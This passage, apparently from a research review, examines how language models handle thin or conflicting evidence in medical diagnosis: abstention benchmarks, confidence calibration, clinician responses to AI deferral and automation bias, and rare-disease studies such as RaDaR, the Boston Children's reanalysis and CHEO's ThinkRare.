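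| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

A model that picked options at random would abstain 25% of the time, and three of the five abstained less often than that. One of the three was GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions. (LLaMA's figures are approximate, because its published rates of abstaining and answering add up to only 95.4%.)

GPT-5's confidence was a better warning than its choices. With the right option removed, it answered 80.8% of the questions wrongly but was more than 80% confident on only 18.6% of them. A threshold at 80% would have withheld about three quarters of its wrong answers. It would also have withheld many right answers on the original questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was only 80.9%. For LLaMA and Mistral, a threshold on stated confidence would have made almost no difference. However, LLaMA's internal probability for the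 option it chose averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four. That would be a useful warning if the same probabilities were clearly higher on questions with a right answer.

The low abstention rates partly reflect the wording of the new option. Deleting the right option removes no information from the question, so a model that knows the answer still has enough information to give it. The accurate response would be "none of these", but models could abstain only by saying that information was lacking. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of general multiple-choice questions, uses separate instructions for abstaining when unsure and abstaining when none of the choices is correct.

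The opposite confusion appears in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which trained models on MedMCQA with an added "I Don't Know" option. One of its examples of correct abstention is a question about what the heat-sensitive label on a vaccine vial indicates. The model chose "I Don't Know" and gave a lack of context as the reason. But the question needed no more context and the right answer was among the options, so the real problem was the model's lack of knowledge. A doctor who believed the model's explanation would look for more information about the case instead of asking someone who knew the answer.

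Tahermazandarani and colleagues also left the options intact and added one of three warnings to the question. The mildest said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. No warning changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points. The abstract says that accuracy fell as uncertainty grew, but the paper's results show no such trend. Under the strongest warning, the models' average confidence fell by 1.1 to 4.1 points.

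The experiment shows that a general warning in the prompt barely changes a model's confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues read this as a failure to take in uncertainty. But the warnings were false because the questions were complete, so a model that checked the question would have been right to stay confident. To test whether models notice thin evidence, researchers have to remove evidence from the questions.

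### Removing a fact from the case

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests models on medical questions with a key fact removed. Half of its roughly 2,000 questions come from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and half from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose removal would most obscure the answer, and rewrote the question without it. Each question has four versions: complete or missing its key fact, each with or without an option to abstain.

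The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, counting how many options a model's prediction set had to include to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows results for five of the models on MedQA when they answered directly, without worked examples.

| Model | Set size, complete question | Set size, abstention option added | Set size, key fact removed | Set size, both changes | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, key fact removed |
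|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2% | 48.9% |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option raises a model's uncertainty far more than removing information does. That is true of the median across all their models, but part of the effect is arithmetic, because the option makes the list longer. When GPT-4.1-nano reasoned step by step, for example, its sets contained every option, so their average size rose from 5 to 6. The direct-answer test showed the reverse pattern for the four models that were most accurate on the complete MedQA questions (GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o), whose sets grew more when the key fact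 was removed than when the option was added. Thin evidence changed these models' probabilities but had little effect on their answers.

Model size did not explain which models abstained. Within the Qwen2.5 family, abstention on questions missing their key fact rose from 9% for the smallest model to 49% for the 7B model, then fell to 21% for the 14B model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference on average, and the Qwen models' built-in "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less.

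Worked examples, some of which had abstention as the right answer, also had little effect on average, but they caused large changes in opposite directions in individual models. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on incomplete MedQA questions from 13% to 29% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%. The examples seem to have taught the models roughly how often to abstain rather than when to.

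The four GPT models never abstained in any condition. A likely reason is that the prompt told them that one of the options was correct and that they should make their best effort to select it. A model that followed this instruction literally would treat abstaining as a mistake. The way the researchers recorded the answers could also explain why the abstention rate was zero for every model in every condition.

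Whether the models should have abstained depends on how much the missing fact mattered. GPT-4.1 chose the right option for 69% of the incomplete questions, compared with 82% of the complete ones, so the remaining facts and the list of options were often enough. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would hold back on 38. The Qwen models under review abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Most of their abstentions were therefore justified, but they failed to abstain on 87% of the questions that called for it.

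### Training a model on diagnostic criteria

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used published diagnostic criteria to decide when evidence is too thin, rather than annotators' opinions, which are expensive to collect. They chose 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system for which professional bodies list the findings required for a diagnosis. A group of cooperating AI agents marked the passages in real hospital notes that met each criterion, and experts checked samples of the work. The researchers then masked some of the marked passages in half of the notes. They labelled these notes uncertain and the intact ones sufficient.

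The researchers trained four 70-billion-parameter models on about 17,000 notes covering 12 of the diseases and called them ConfiDx. Each model had to output a diagnosis, the evidence for it, whether that evidence was sufficient and, if not, what was missing. In one example, ConfiDx diagnosed acute liver failure but flagged that the note did not rule out earlier cirrhosis, a step the criteria require. A doctor can then check the patient's history.

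On new notes about the 12 diseases, the best model without the ConfiDx training recognised 5.7% of the uncertain notes, while the ConfiDx models recognised 59% to 66%. The 409 notes on the other six diseases tested whether the models could also recognise uncertainty in diseases left out of that training.

| Six diseases left out of training | Before training | ConfiDx |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | about 20% | 26% to 29% |
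| Uncertain notes recognised (average) | 4.6% | 47.1% |
| F1 for recognising uncertain notes (average) | 0.083 | 0.497 |

Despite the rise from 4.6% to 47.1%, the F1 score casts doubt on whether the models had learned to recognise thin evidence in general. Together with the 47.1%, it implies that only about 53% of the models' flags were correct. Since half of the notes were uncertain, this means the models flagged about 47% of the uncertain notes and about 42% of the sufficient ones. These are estimates from averages over four models, but they imply that a flag on an unfamiliar disease carried very little information. For the best model on the 12 familiar diseases, the same calculation implies that 77% of flags were correct.

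This makes sense if the skill depends on knowing the criteria, because a model that misdiagnoses seven patients in ten will usually check the note against the wrong criteria. The models were also poor at identifying what was missing. On the six left-out diseases, at most 19% of their explanations of the uncertainty were correct.

Even these six diseases were more familiar to the models than a new disease would be. They were absent only from the final stage of training, and the underlying models had probably already been trained on text about all of them. Zhou and colleagues also excluded any disease without clear published criteria, which rules out every disease new to medicine and probably many of the rarest ones.

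A smaller test measured whether models could apply diagnostic criteria without having to recall them. For each of 20 published case reports, the researchers gave the models the right diagnosis and its criteria and asked whether the evidence was sufficient. Five large general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were right 45% to 65% of the time, and the ConfiDx models 80% to 90%. With only 20 reports, each one moves a score by five points. Still, the general-purpose models, all from early 2025 or before, had trouble judging the evidence even when given the criteria.

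### The start of a case

Evidence is usually thinnest at a patient's first visit, when a doctor lists the diseases that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis). Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested this stage separately at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the patient's history and symptoms, then added examination findings and test results in stages.

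Mass General Brigham's press summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper it summarizes says only that the failure rate "often" exceeded 80%. The same group's earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, also found that ChatGPT was weak at differential diagnosis. ChatGPT's final diagnoses were right only 76.9% of the time, so final diagnosis has clearly improved since then.

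The 80% figure exaggerates the weakness, because a model got credit only if it included every correct disease and no incorrect one. If a model classifies each of ten listed diseases correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole list right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time, a failure rate of 80%. In a regression on the study's ordinary accuracy measure, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, a real but much less alarming gap. The researchers also switched off optional reasoning modes and did not test clinicians on the same questions.

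Rao and colleagues argue that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate can't establish this, because it includes lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short. If they are right, premature collapse is a serious problem for rare diseases. In the teaching cases, the model got the next test results whatever it had listed, so it could recover from a bad start. But doctors in a clinic mostly order tests for the diseases they are considering, so if the patient's disease isn't on the list, they may never order the test that would reveal it.

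### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A record can also contain many findings that conflict. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) compared how missing and conflicting evidence affect a model's confidence. He wrote 45 short cases of older patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1-nano each case in three formats, for a total of 135 trials. In each trial, the model chose a diagnosis, gave a confidence level and indicated whether it needed more information.

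Missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 percentage points on average, while conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1, which could easily be chance. Naming the two diagnoses in the prompt instead of labeling them with letters lowered it by 3.2 points, so even the drop from missing information was modest. When asked yes or no whether it needed more information, the model answered correctly in all 45 trials with missing evidence but in only 29 of the 45 with conflicting evidence.

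Most of the cases were easy, and the model chose the right diagnosis in 93.5% of the trials that had one. It did worst on cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer-type disease but included signs of depression, where it was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%. These results come from nine trials, with three cases each presented in three formats. GPT-5.5 made no errors when Nazzal ran the same test on it, so the test can't show whether that model is less confident when it is wrong.

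Models' weak response to conflicting evidence matters more for unfamiliar diseases than their weak response to missing evidence. A patient with a disease nobody has described may have a complete record in which some findings fit one known disease and the rest fit another. A model that lowers its confidence only when information is missing would not lower it for that patient.

### Ticking a box and raising doubt

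Most of these studies told the model that it could express doubt. Tahermazandarani's and Machcha's teams listed doubt as an option, Zhou's team trained the models to report on their doubt every time, and Nazzal asked about it in each trial. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot, or a doctor who pastes in a record and asks for the diagnosis, usually gives no such prompt.

Inviting a model to abstain can also produce abstentions that don't reflect real doubt, as the title of *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) indicates. After a model answers "Unknown", the study uses follow-up prompts to ask whether the question was too difficult for it or had no determinable answer. Another follow-up removes the "Unknown" option and makes the model choose again. How often a model selects an abstention option therefore can't show how often it would express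 doubt unprompted. The rate could be too high because the option encourages abstention, or too low because the instructions discourage it, as in MedAbstain. Measuring spontaneous doubt requires free-text answers. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general benchmark, uses a second language model to check such answers for signs of abstention.

The most direct medical evidence on how models express doubt in free-form answers comes from BODHI, a framework that prompts them to seek context and hedge. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in under 8% of written cases without the framework and in 97% with it. For another model, the rate rose from zero to about 74%. Both models could therefore ask useful questions but almost never did so without the framework. The figures don't show how often the models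 would also question a doctor whose record was already complete. Doctors would soon learn to ignore a model that asked every time, which would make its questions useless.

### Another test or another expert

Abstaining is only useful if it leads to the right next step. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a patient in intensive care with chest pain, breathlessness and fatigue, who may have had a heart attack or may have takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakening of the heart that looks like one. The evidence is thin because the patient has not yet had a clear image taken of the coronary arteries. The model should request that image instead of sending the record to a cardiologist, who would ask for the same test.

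For a man who came to hospital in 2019 with VEXAS, which nobody had yet described, further routine tests might only have made the usual misdiagnosis, relapsing polychondritis, look more secure. A system like ConfiDx could have found that he met the criteria for relapsing polychondritis and reported that the evidence was sufficient. It might have helped if someone had noticed that his other findings and his poor response to treatment did not fit that diagnosis, and had sent him to researchers who were collecting unexplained cases.

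| | The model can name the disease | The model can't name the disease |
|---|---|---|
| **The record is complete** | Diagnose | Refer to an expert, or report an unexplained case |
| **The record is thin** | Request the missing test | Request the test, then refer if the findings still don't fit |

MedAbstain and ConfiDx mostly test the lower left of this table. Answer removal resembles the upper right only because someone deleted a well-known answer from a list. A model could pass by producing the deleted answer and finding no match in the list, which it can't do for a disease it has never learned. None of the studies tests the lower right, where many patients with undiagnosed rare diseases begin.

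The two columns also have different warning signs. When the record is thin, some criteria haven't been checked, and each unchecked criterion suggests a test. When the disease is unknown, the leading diagnosis is more likely to leave findings unexplained. A single confidence score or abstention option doesn't distinguish between these situations, much as Yang and Wu argued when they separated asking for evidence from handing over to a clinician. A better benchmark would include cases for all four cells and score the model's next step as well as its decision to abstain. A model would lose points for ordering another blood count when the record is already full, or for calling in a specialist when only a blood count is missing.

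## Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice and to its absence

Even when a model defers the right cases, the outcome depends on what the clinician does with them. Most studies of deferral only simulate this step, using decisions that clinicians made without AI as the outcomes of deferred cases, as the CoDoC tests did with past mammogram readings. This assumes that clinicians who know an AI has withheld its opinion decide as well as those who never had an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

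### Withholding the wrong predictions

The 259 participants were clinicians from nine US states who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment, so every case required three separate decisions.

Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients. They did the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each of the three diseases from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of the scores. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the disease, and that they should judge for themselves.

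The researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to choose the predictions to hide, which no hospital could do. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and to imitate an imperfect system, they included some correct ones, about 11% of those hidden. The table covers only decisions about those 28.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decision correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
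| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnosis correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Disease wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. When a patient had the disease, a wrong prediction was a low score, which misleadingly labeled the disease "unlikely", and clinicians failed to treat about as often when they saw the deferral message instead. Undertreatment may also be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

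Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing score for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the others. Either would make clinicians less likely to diagnose a deferred disease. Consistent with this, clinicians missed more diseases after a deferral than they did without AI, but also wrongly diagnosed fewer. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

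The evidence against deferral is weaker than it looks from the treatment figures alone. Diagnostic accuracy was the study's preregistered main outcome, and withholding the AI's advice restored it almost completely. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

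Clinicians also benefited from the 107 predictions that stayed visible, most of which were right. On these, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the deferral group and 81% in the group shown every prediction. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. Deferral gave the highest accuracy, but the choice of which predictions to withhold was nearly perfect.

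### The RaDaR trial

That experiment used diseases the clinicians treat all the time. Chen and colleagues instead ran a randomized trial of their rare disease model, RaDaR, with 84 physicians from 28 hospitals. The physicians worked in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology, and those who finished had a median of four years' experience. Each received five of 50 real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, with the records cut off before any definitive test. They diagnosed each case unaided, then again with internet search. One group could also use RaDaR, while the control group could not use any language model.

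| Outcome | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct before help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| High confidence when wrong | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis per five cases. The analysis excluded the eight physicians who dropped out. Most of them had probably been in the RaDaR group, so leaving them out could slightly inflate the result.

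The trial does not report accuracy separately for cases that RaDaR itself got wrong, so it can't show how often the model's advice led physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis. Physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose, since only about one in eight of their first answers was right. More worryingly, RaDaR reduced the total number of errors but increased the number made with high confidence, which a physician would see little reason to refer. The published rates imply about 72 errors per 100 cases in the control group, 20 of them made with high confidence, and about 51 in the RaDaR group, 33 of them with high confidence. This analysis was exploratory, and a larger trial should repeat it.

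### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that a system fails to flag.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

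Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong AI advice can overstate how often it misleads them, however, because people and models often make the same mistakes independently. In a randomized trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

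Doctors find it harder to notice wrong advice when a disease is rare. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a system called PULSE on 82 difficult hormonal cases. Junior specialists working alone correctly diagnosed 25.6% of the ultra-rare diseases. After reviewing PULSE's suggestions, all five specialists in this part of the study scored between 46.7% and 50.0%, although their scores had varied widely beforehand.

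PULSE helped the specialists a lot, but they were rarely right when it was wrong. Its first diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases, and the published percentages imply that each specialist was also wrong in 32 to 35 of those. Many would have been wrong anyway, given how hard the cases were. Six other physicians, three of them residents, saw PULSE's output while they were still working on each case. They were right in 3 to 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong, but they missed diagnoses that it got right more often than the specialists did. The timing of the advice may not explain these differences, since the two groups were made up of different people. PULSE also tended to favour rare, complicated explanations, for example by diagnosing an inherited cholesterol disorder as its much rarer severe form.

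Doctors can also reject good advice about rare diseases. In the *RareLens* experiment, 23 physicians screened 1,287 patients, 371 of whom had a rare disease. They flagged 36.9% of the rare disease patients on their own and 56.9% after seeing the system's assessment, while the system alone flagged 78.4%. Some of their resistance was reasonable, because the published accuracy figures imply that the system raised at least twice as many false alarms as the physicians did. After seeing its advice, they corrected 49.8% of their wrong screening decisions (roughly 150) and changed 7.3% of their right ones to wrong ones (roughly 70).

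Specialists may resist wrong advice better when they can check it against something visible. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare brittle-bone disease. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. Most of the AI's errors in those instances were missed fractures. The count leaves out any fractures that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed.

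### How to present a deferral

A system that withholds its diagnosis can show nothing, show a notice, show its candidates without endorsing any, or explain why it is deferring. No experiment has compared all four on rare diseases, but there is some evidence on each.

If a system displays only the problems it finds, an unmarked deferral looks the same as a clean result. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. They would have missed some of these abnormalities without the AI, as the lung pathology trial illustrates, but the figure gives little reason to expect doctors to notice an unmarked deferral.

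In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Their model had deferred on all 80 photographs. For each one, participants saw the model's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both or neither. They were most accurate when they saw only the notice.

This result looks more encouraging than the one from Jabbour and colleagues, but each photograph posed a single question. In the hospital cases, clinicians saw a deferral on one disease next to scores for others, which made the deferral easier to read as a "no". A rare disease system that ranks many candidates would be closer to the hospital cases. A notice such as "pneumonia not assessed, still to be ruled out" might work better than "the model defers to you", but this would need testing.

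Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on personal finance decisions that compared an AI that sometimes withheld advice with one that always gave it. Withholding made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept advice, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement, but tended to make everyone else less willing. If doctors react the same way, frequent deferrals could help specialists but make generalists less receptive to a correct suggestion of a rare disease.

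The nearest test of showing doctors a list of possible diseases without endorsing any of them is the version of the wildlife experiment that combined the deferral notice with a prediction. It did worse than the notice alone, but the researchers had chosen the photographs so that half of the predictions were wrong, which makes a prediction on a yes-or-no question no better than a coin toss. A list of diseases can include one that the doctor would never have thought of. PULSE had the right disease among its four suggestions in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for its first suggestion alone, so hiding the whole list would discard useful information. Doctors may still treat the first name as a diagnosis, even if the list is labelled as unendorsed.

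The evidence on how clinicians respond to an AI's stated reasons concerns reasons for giving an answer, not for withholding one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians a model's answers to dermatology questions along with passages from its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages at random. The result is consistent with an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice,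 according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

Explaining why an AI is deferring might be safer than explaining a diagnosis, because the explanation doesn't argue for a particular answer. For example, "No candidate explains the low platelet count" gives a doctor something to check and suggests whom to ask. But a plausible wrong reason could lead the doctor to order the wrong test, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that doctors would often believe it.

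### Busy clinics and unfamiliar diseases

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of diagnostic language models use fixed written cases. In a clinic, advice can also change which questions a doctor asks and which tests they order. Errors may be less frequent there too, and doctors who rarely catch an AI making a mistake may stop looking for mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI-assisted cases contained a prediction chosen because it was probably wrong, whereas pathologists in the lung trial saw a wrong prediction in 2.3% of readings.

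*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that wrong advice overturned a correct assessment in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the damage to performance more severe. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found less influence than the vignettes would suggest. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. However, notes are an imperfect record of a doctor's thinking, and the chatbot's main task was to prepare patients for a specialist visit.

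The experiments provide the least evidence about diseases the clinician has never seen. The unaided physicians in the RaDaR trial were right about 12% of the time, so even if a deferral left their judgement unchanged, most of the deferred patients would get a wrong diagnosis or none. The experiments also mainly scored physicians' immediate answers, not the tests they would order or the referrals they would make. For a disease new to medicine, an experiment would have to score those next steps instead and check whether a deferral improved them.

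## Results from unsolved patients and hospital records

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave a language model the records of 376 patients whose cases specialists had failed to solve. They followed up the model's best suggestions until a laboratory could confirm them.

### How the Boston study checked each lead

OpenAI's own account, *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), describes using o3 Deep Research, a model that can search the scientific literature. For each patient, the model received a file without identifying details that gave the patient's age, gender, findings in standard terms and sometimes a doctor's notes. The file also included a table of the patient's genetic variants, showing how rare each one was, its likely effect on the protein, its classification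 in the public database ClinVar and the quality of the reading. Most files also covered both biological parents.

The researchers had already narrowed the search before using the model. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, says that a genome yields about 500,000 variants and that removing the common ones leaves several thousand. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and justify it from the patient's findings, the inheritance pattern, the variant and the literature. Beggs says it usually named two to six candidates, and sometimes none was right.

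At least two team members reviewed each candidate using the framework clinical laboratories use to grade variants, and settled disagreements by consensus. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory confirmed it, and the patient's clinical team gave the family the result.

The team had first refined its instructions to the model on solved cases. The model found the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 patients with neuromuscular disease. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used such cases to correct the model's common mistakes. In an early batch of 20, the model's one apparent error was actually the researchers' mistake, because they had recorded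 only one of the patient's two genetic conditions.

### Eighteen diagnoses

| Group | Patients diagnosed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

The sudden death cases lower the average a lot, probably because fewer of them have a single-gene explanation. Without them, the yield is 16 of 176, or 9.1%. The psychosis group has the highest yield but only 15 patients, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 38%.

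Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records the team reviewed didn't include those diagnoses. The other 11 amount to 2.9% of the patients. The seven are still useful evidence that the model's leads can be right, since other doctors reached the same answers independently.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many diagnoses depended on the model. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and an updated conventional search might have found it. OpenAI notes that similar reanalysis projects also solve a single-digit percentage of heavily reviewed cases.

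A simple database search would have been less likely to find some of the others. In one psychosis case, the patient's variant table did not list the cause, a missing piece of chromosome 22. The model inferred it from a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome and from the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. The model also sometimes proposed two genes when it was told to name one, and in one patient two genes helped explain the muscle and developmental problems.

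### Why a useful ranking isn't calibration

The model also scored its confidence. On the solved cases, the mean minimum score (presumably the lower score from each patient's two runs) was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. The scores helped reviewers focus on the most promising candidates. If a team has time to check 100 leads, the score only needs to be one that tends to put the right ones near the top.

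OpenAI says the scores were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. Even scores calibrated on the solved cases would mislead on the unsolved ones, because right answers are much less common there. The model was right in both runs for 86% of patients in the two larger solved sets, but its leads produced a diagnosis for only 4.8% of the unsolved patients.

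Suppose the model gives one lead per patient and, in both groups, 80% of correct leads and 10% of wrong ones score above 80. These two rates are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Solved cases | Unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right leads | 860 | 48 |
| Right leads scoring above 80 | 688 | 38 |
| Wrong leads scoring above 80 | 14 | 95 |
| Share of high-scoring leads that are right | 98% | 29% |

The score separates right leads from wrong ones equally well in both groups, but a lead with a high score is almost certainly right in one group and has less than a one-in-three chance of being right in the other. Correcting the scores for unsolved patients would require knowing which of their leads were right, and 95% of these patients still have no diagnosis.

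The reviewers could also see the scores, so they may have looked harder at high-scoring leads. If they dismissed a correct lead because of its low score, the patient would have remained unsolved and nobody would have counted the lead as a success. This would make the scores look more reliable than they are.

### The uncounted work of checking false leads

The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused. Beggs's range of two to six candidates per patient implies roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates in total, or 42 to 125 for each diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every candidate, one diagnosis would take 14 to 42 hours of expert time. If they each spent an hour on every candidate, it would take about 84 to 250 hours.

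The real figure could lie outside both ranges. Catherine Brownstein, the Manton Center's scientific director for gene discovery, said at the OpenAI event that she may spend several hours on a variant before ruling it out. The model's written justification should shorten this work, and reviewers can reject some candidates at a glance. The model itself adds only six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

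Without a count of false leads, a hospital can't judge when the model should withhold a suggestion. Raising the score threshold would save expert time but might miss diagnoses, so the hospital would need to know how many expert hours each threshold would take and how many diagnoses it would miss.

### ThinkRare: referring children without naming a disease

A system that only flags patients for referral doesn't need to identify their disease. ThinkRare, developed at CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, is already in routine use. University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids* describes it as a set of rules applied to about 300,000 patient records. When a child meets the criteria, ThinkRare prompts clinicians to consider a referral for genetic testing. Experts wrote the criteria to cover rare genetic disease in general, so the rules can flag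 a child whose disease a diagnostic model has never learned.

CHEO Research Institute (2026) reported in February that doctors had referred 41 flagged children to its genetics service and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) gives a total of 21 diagnoses by August. If the rate was still 70%, about 30 children had received results by then. The University of Ottawa's undated page gives a rate of 71%, compared with about a third for children referred in the usual way.

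That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the rules are better than doctors at choosing which children to refer. A rule that flags only the clearest cases will have a high success rate, while doctors also refer children with less clear cases.

The 70% figure also leaves out flagged children who were never referred. ThinkRare flags about five to ten patients a month. CHEO Research Institute's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder* describes a boy it flagged in September 2024, so the system was running by then. If that rate held, it would have flagged about 85 to 170 children by February 2026, at least twice the number referred. Some referrals may have been pending, and doctors may have had good reasons to reject others, but the share of flags that lead to a diagnosis is probably well below 70%.

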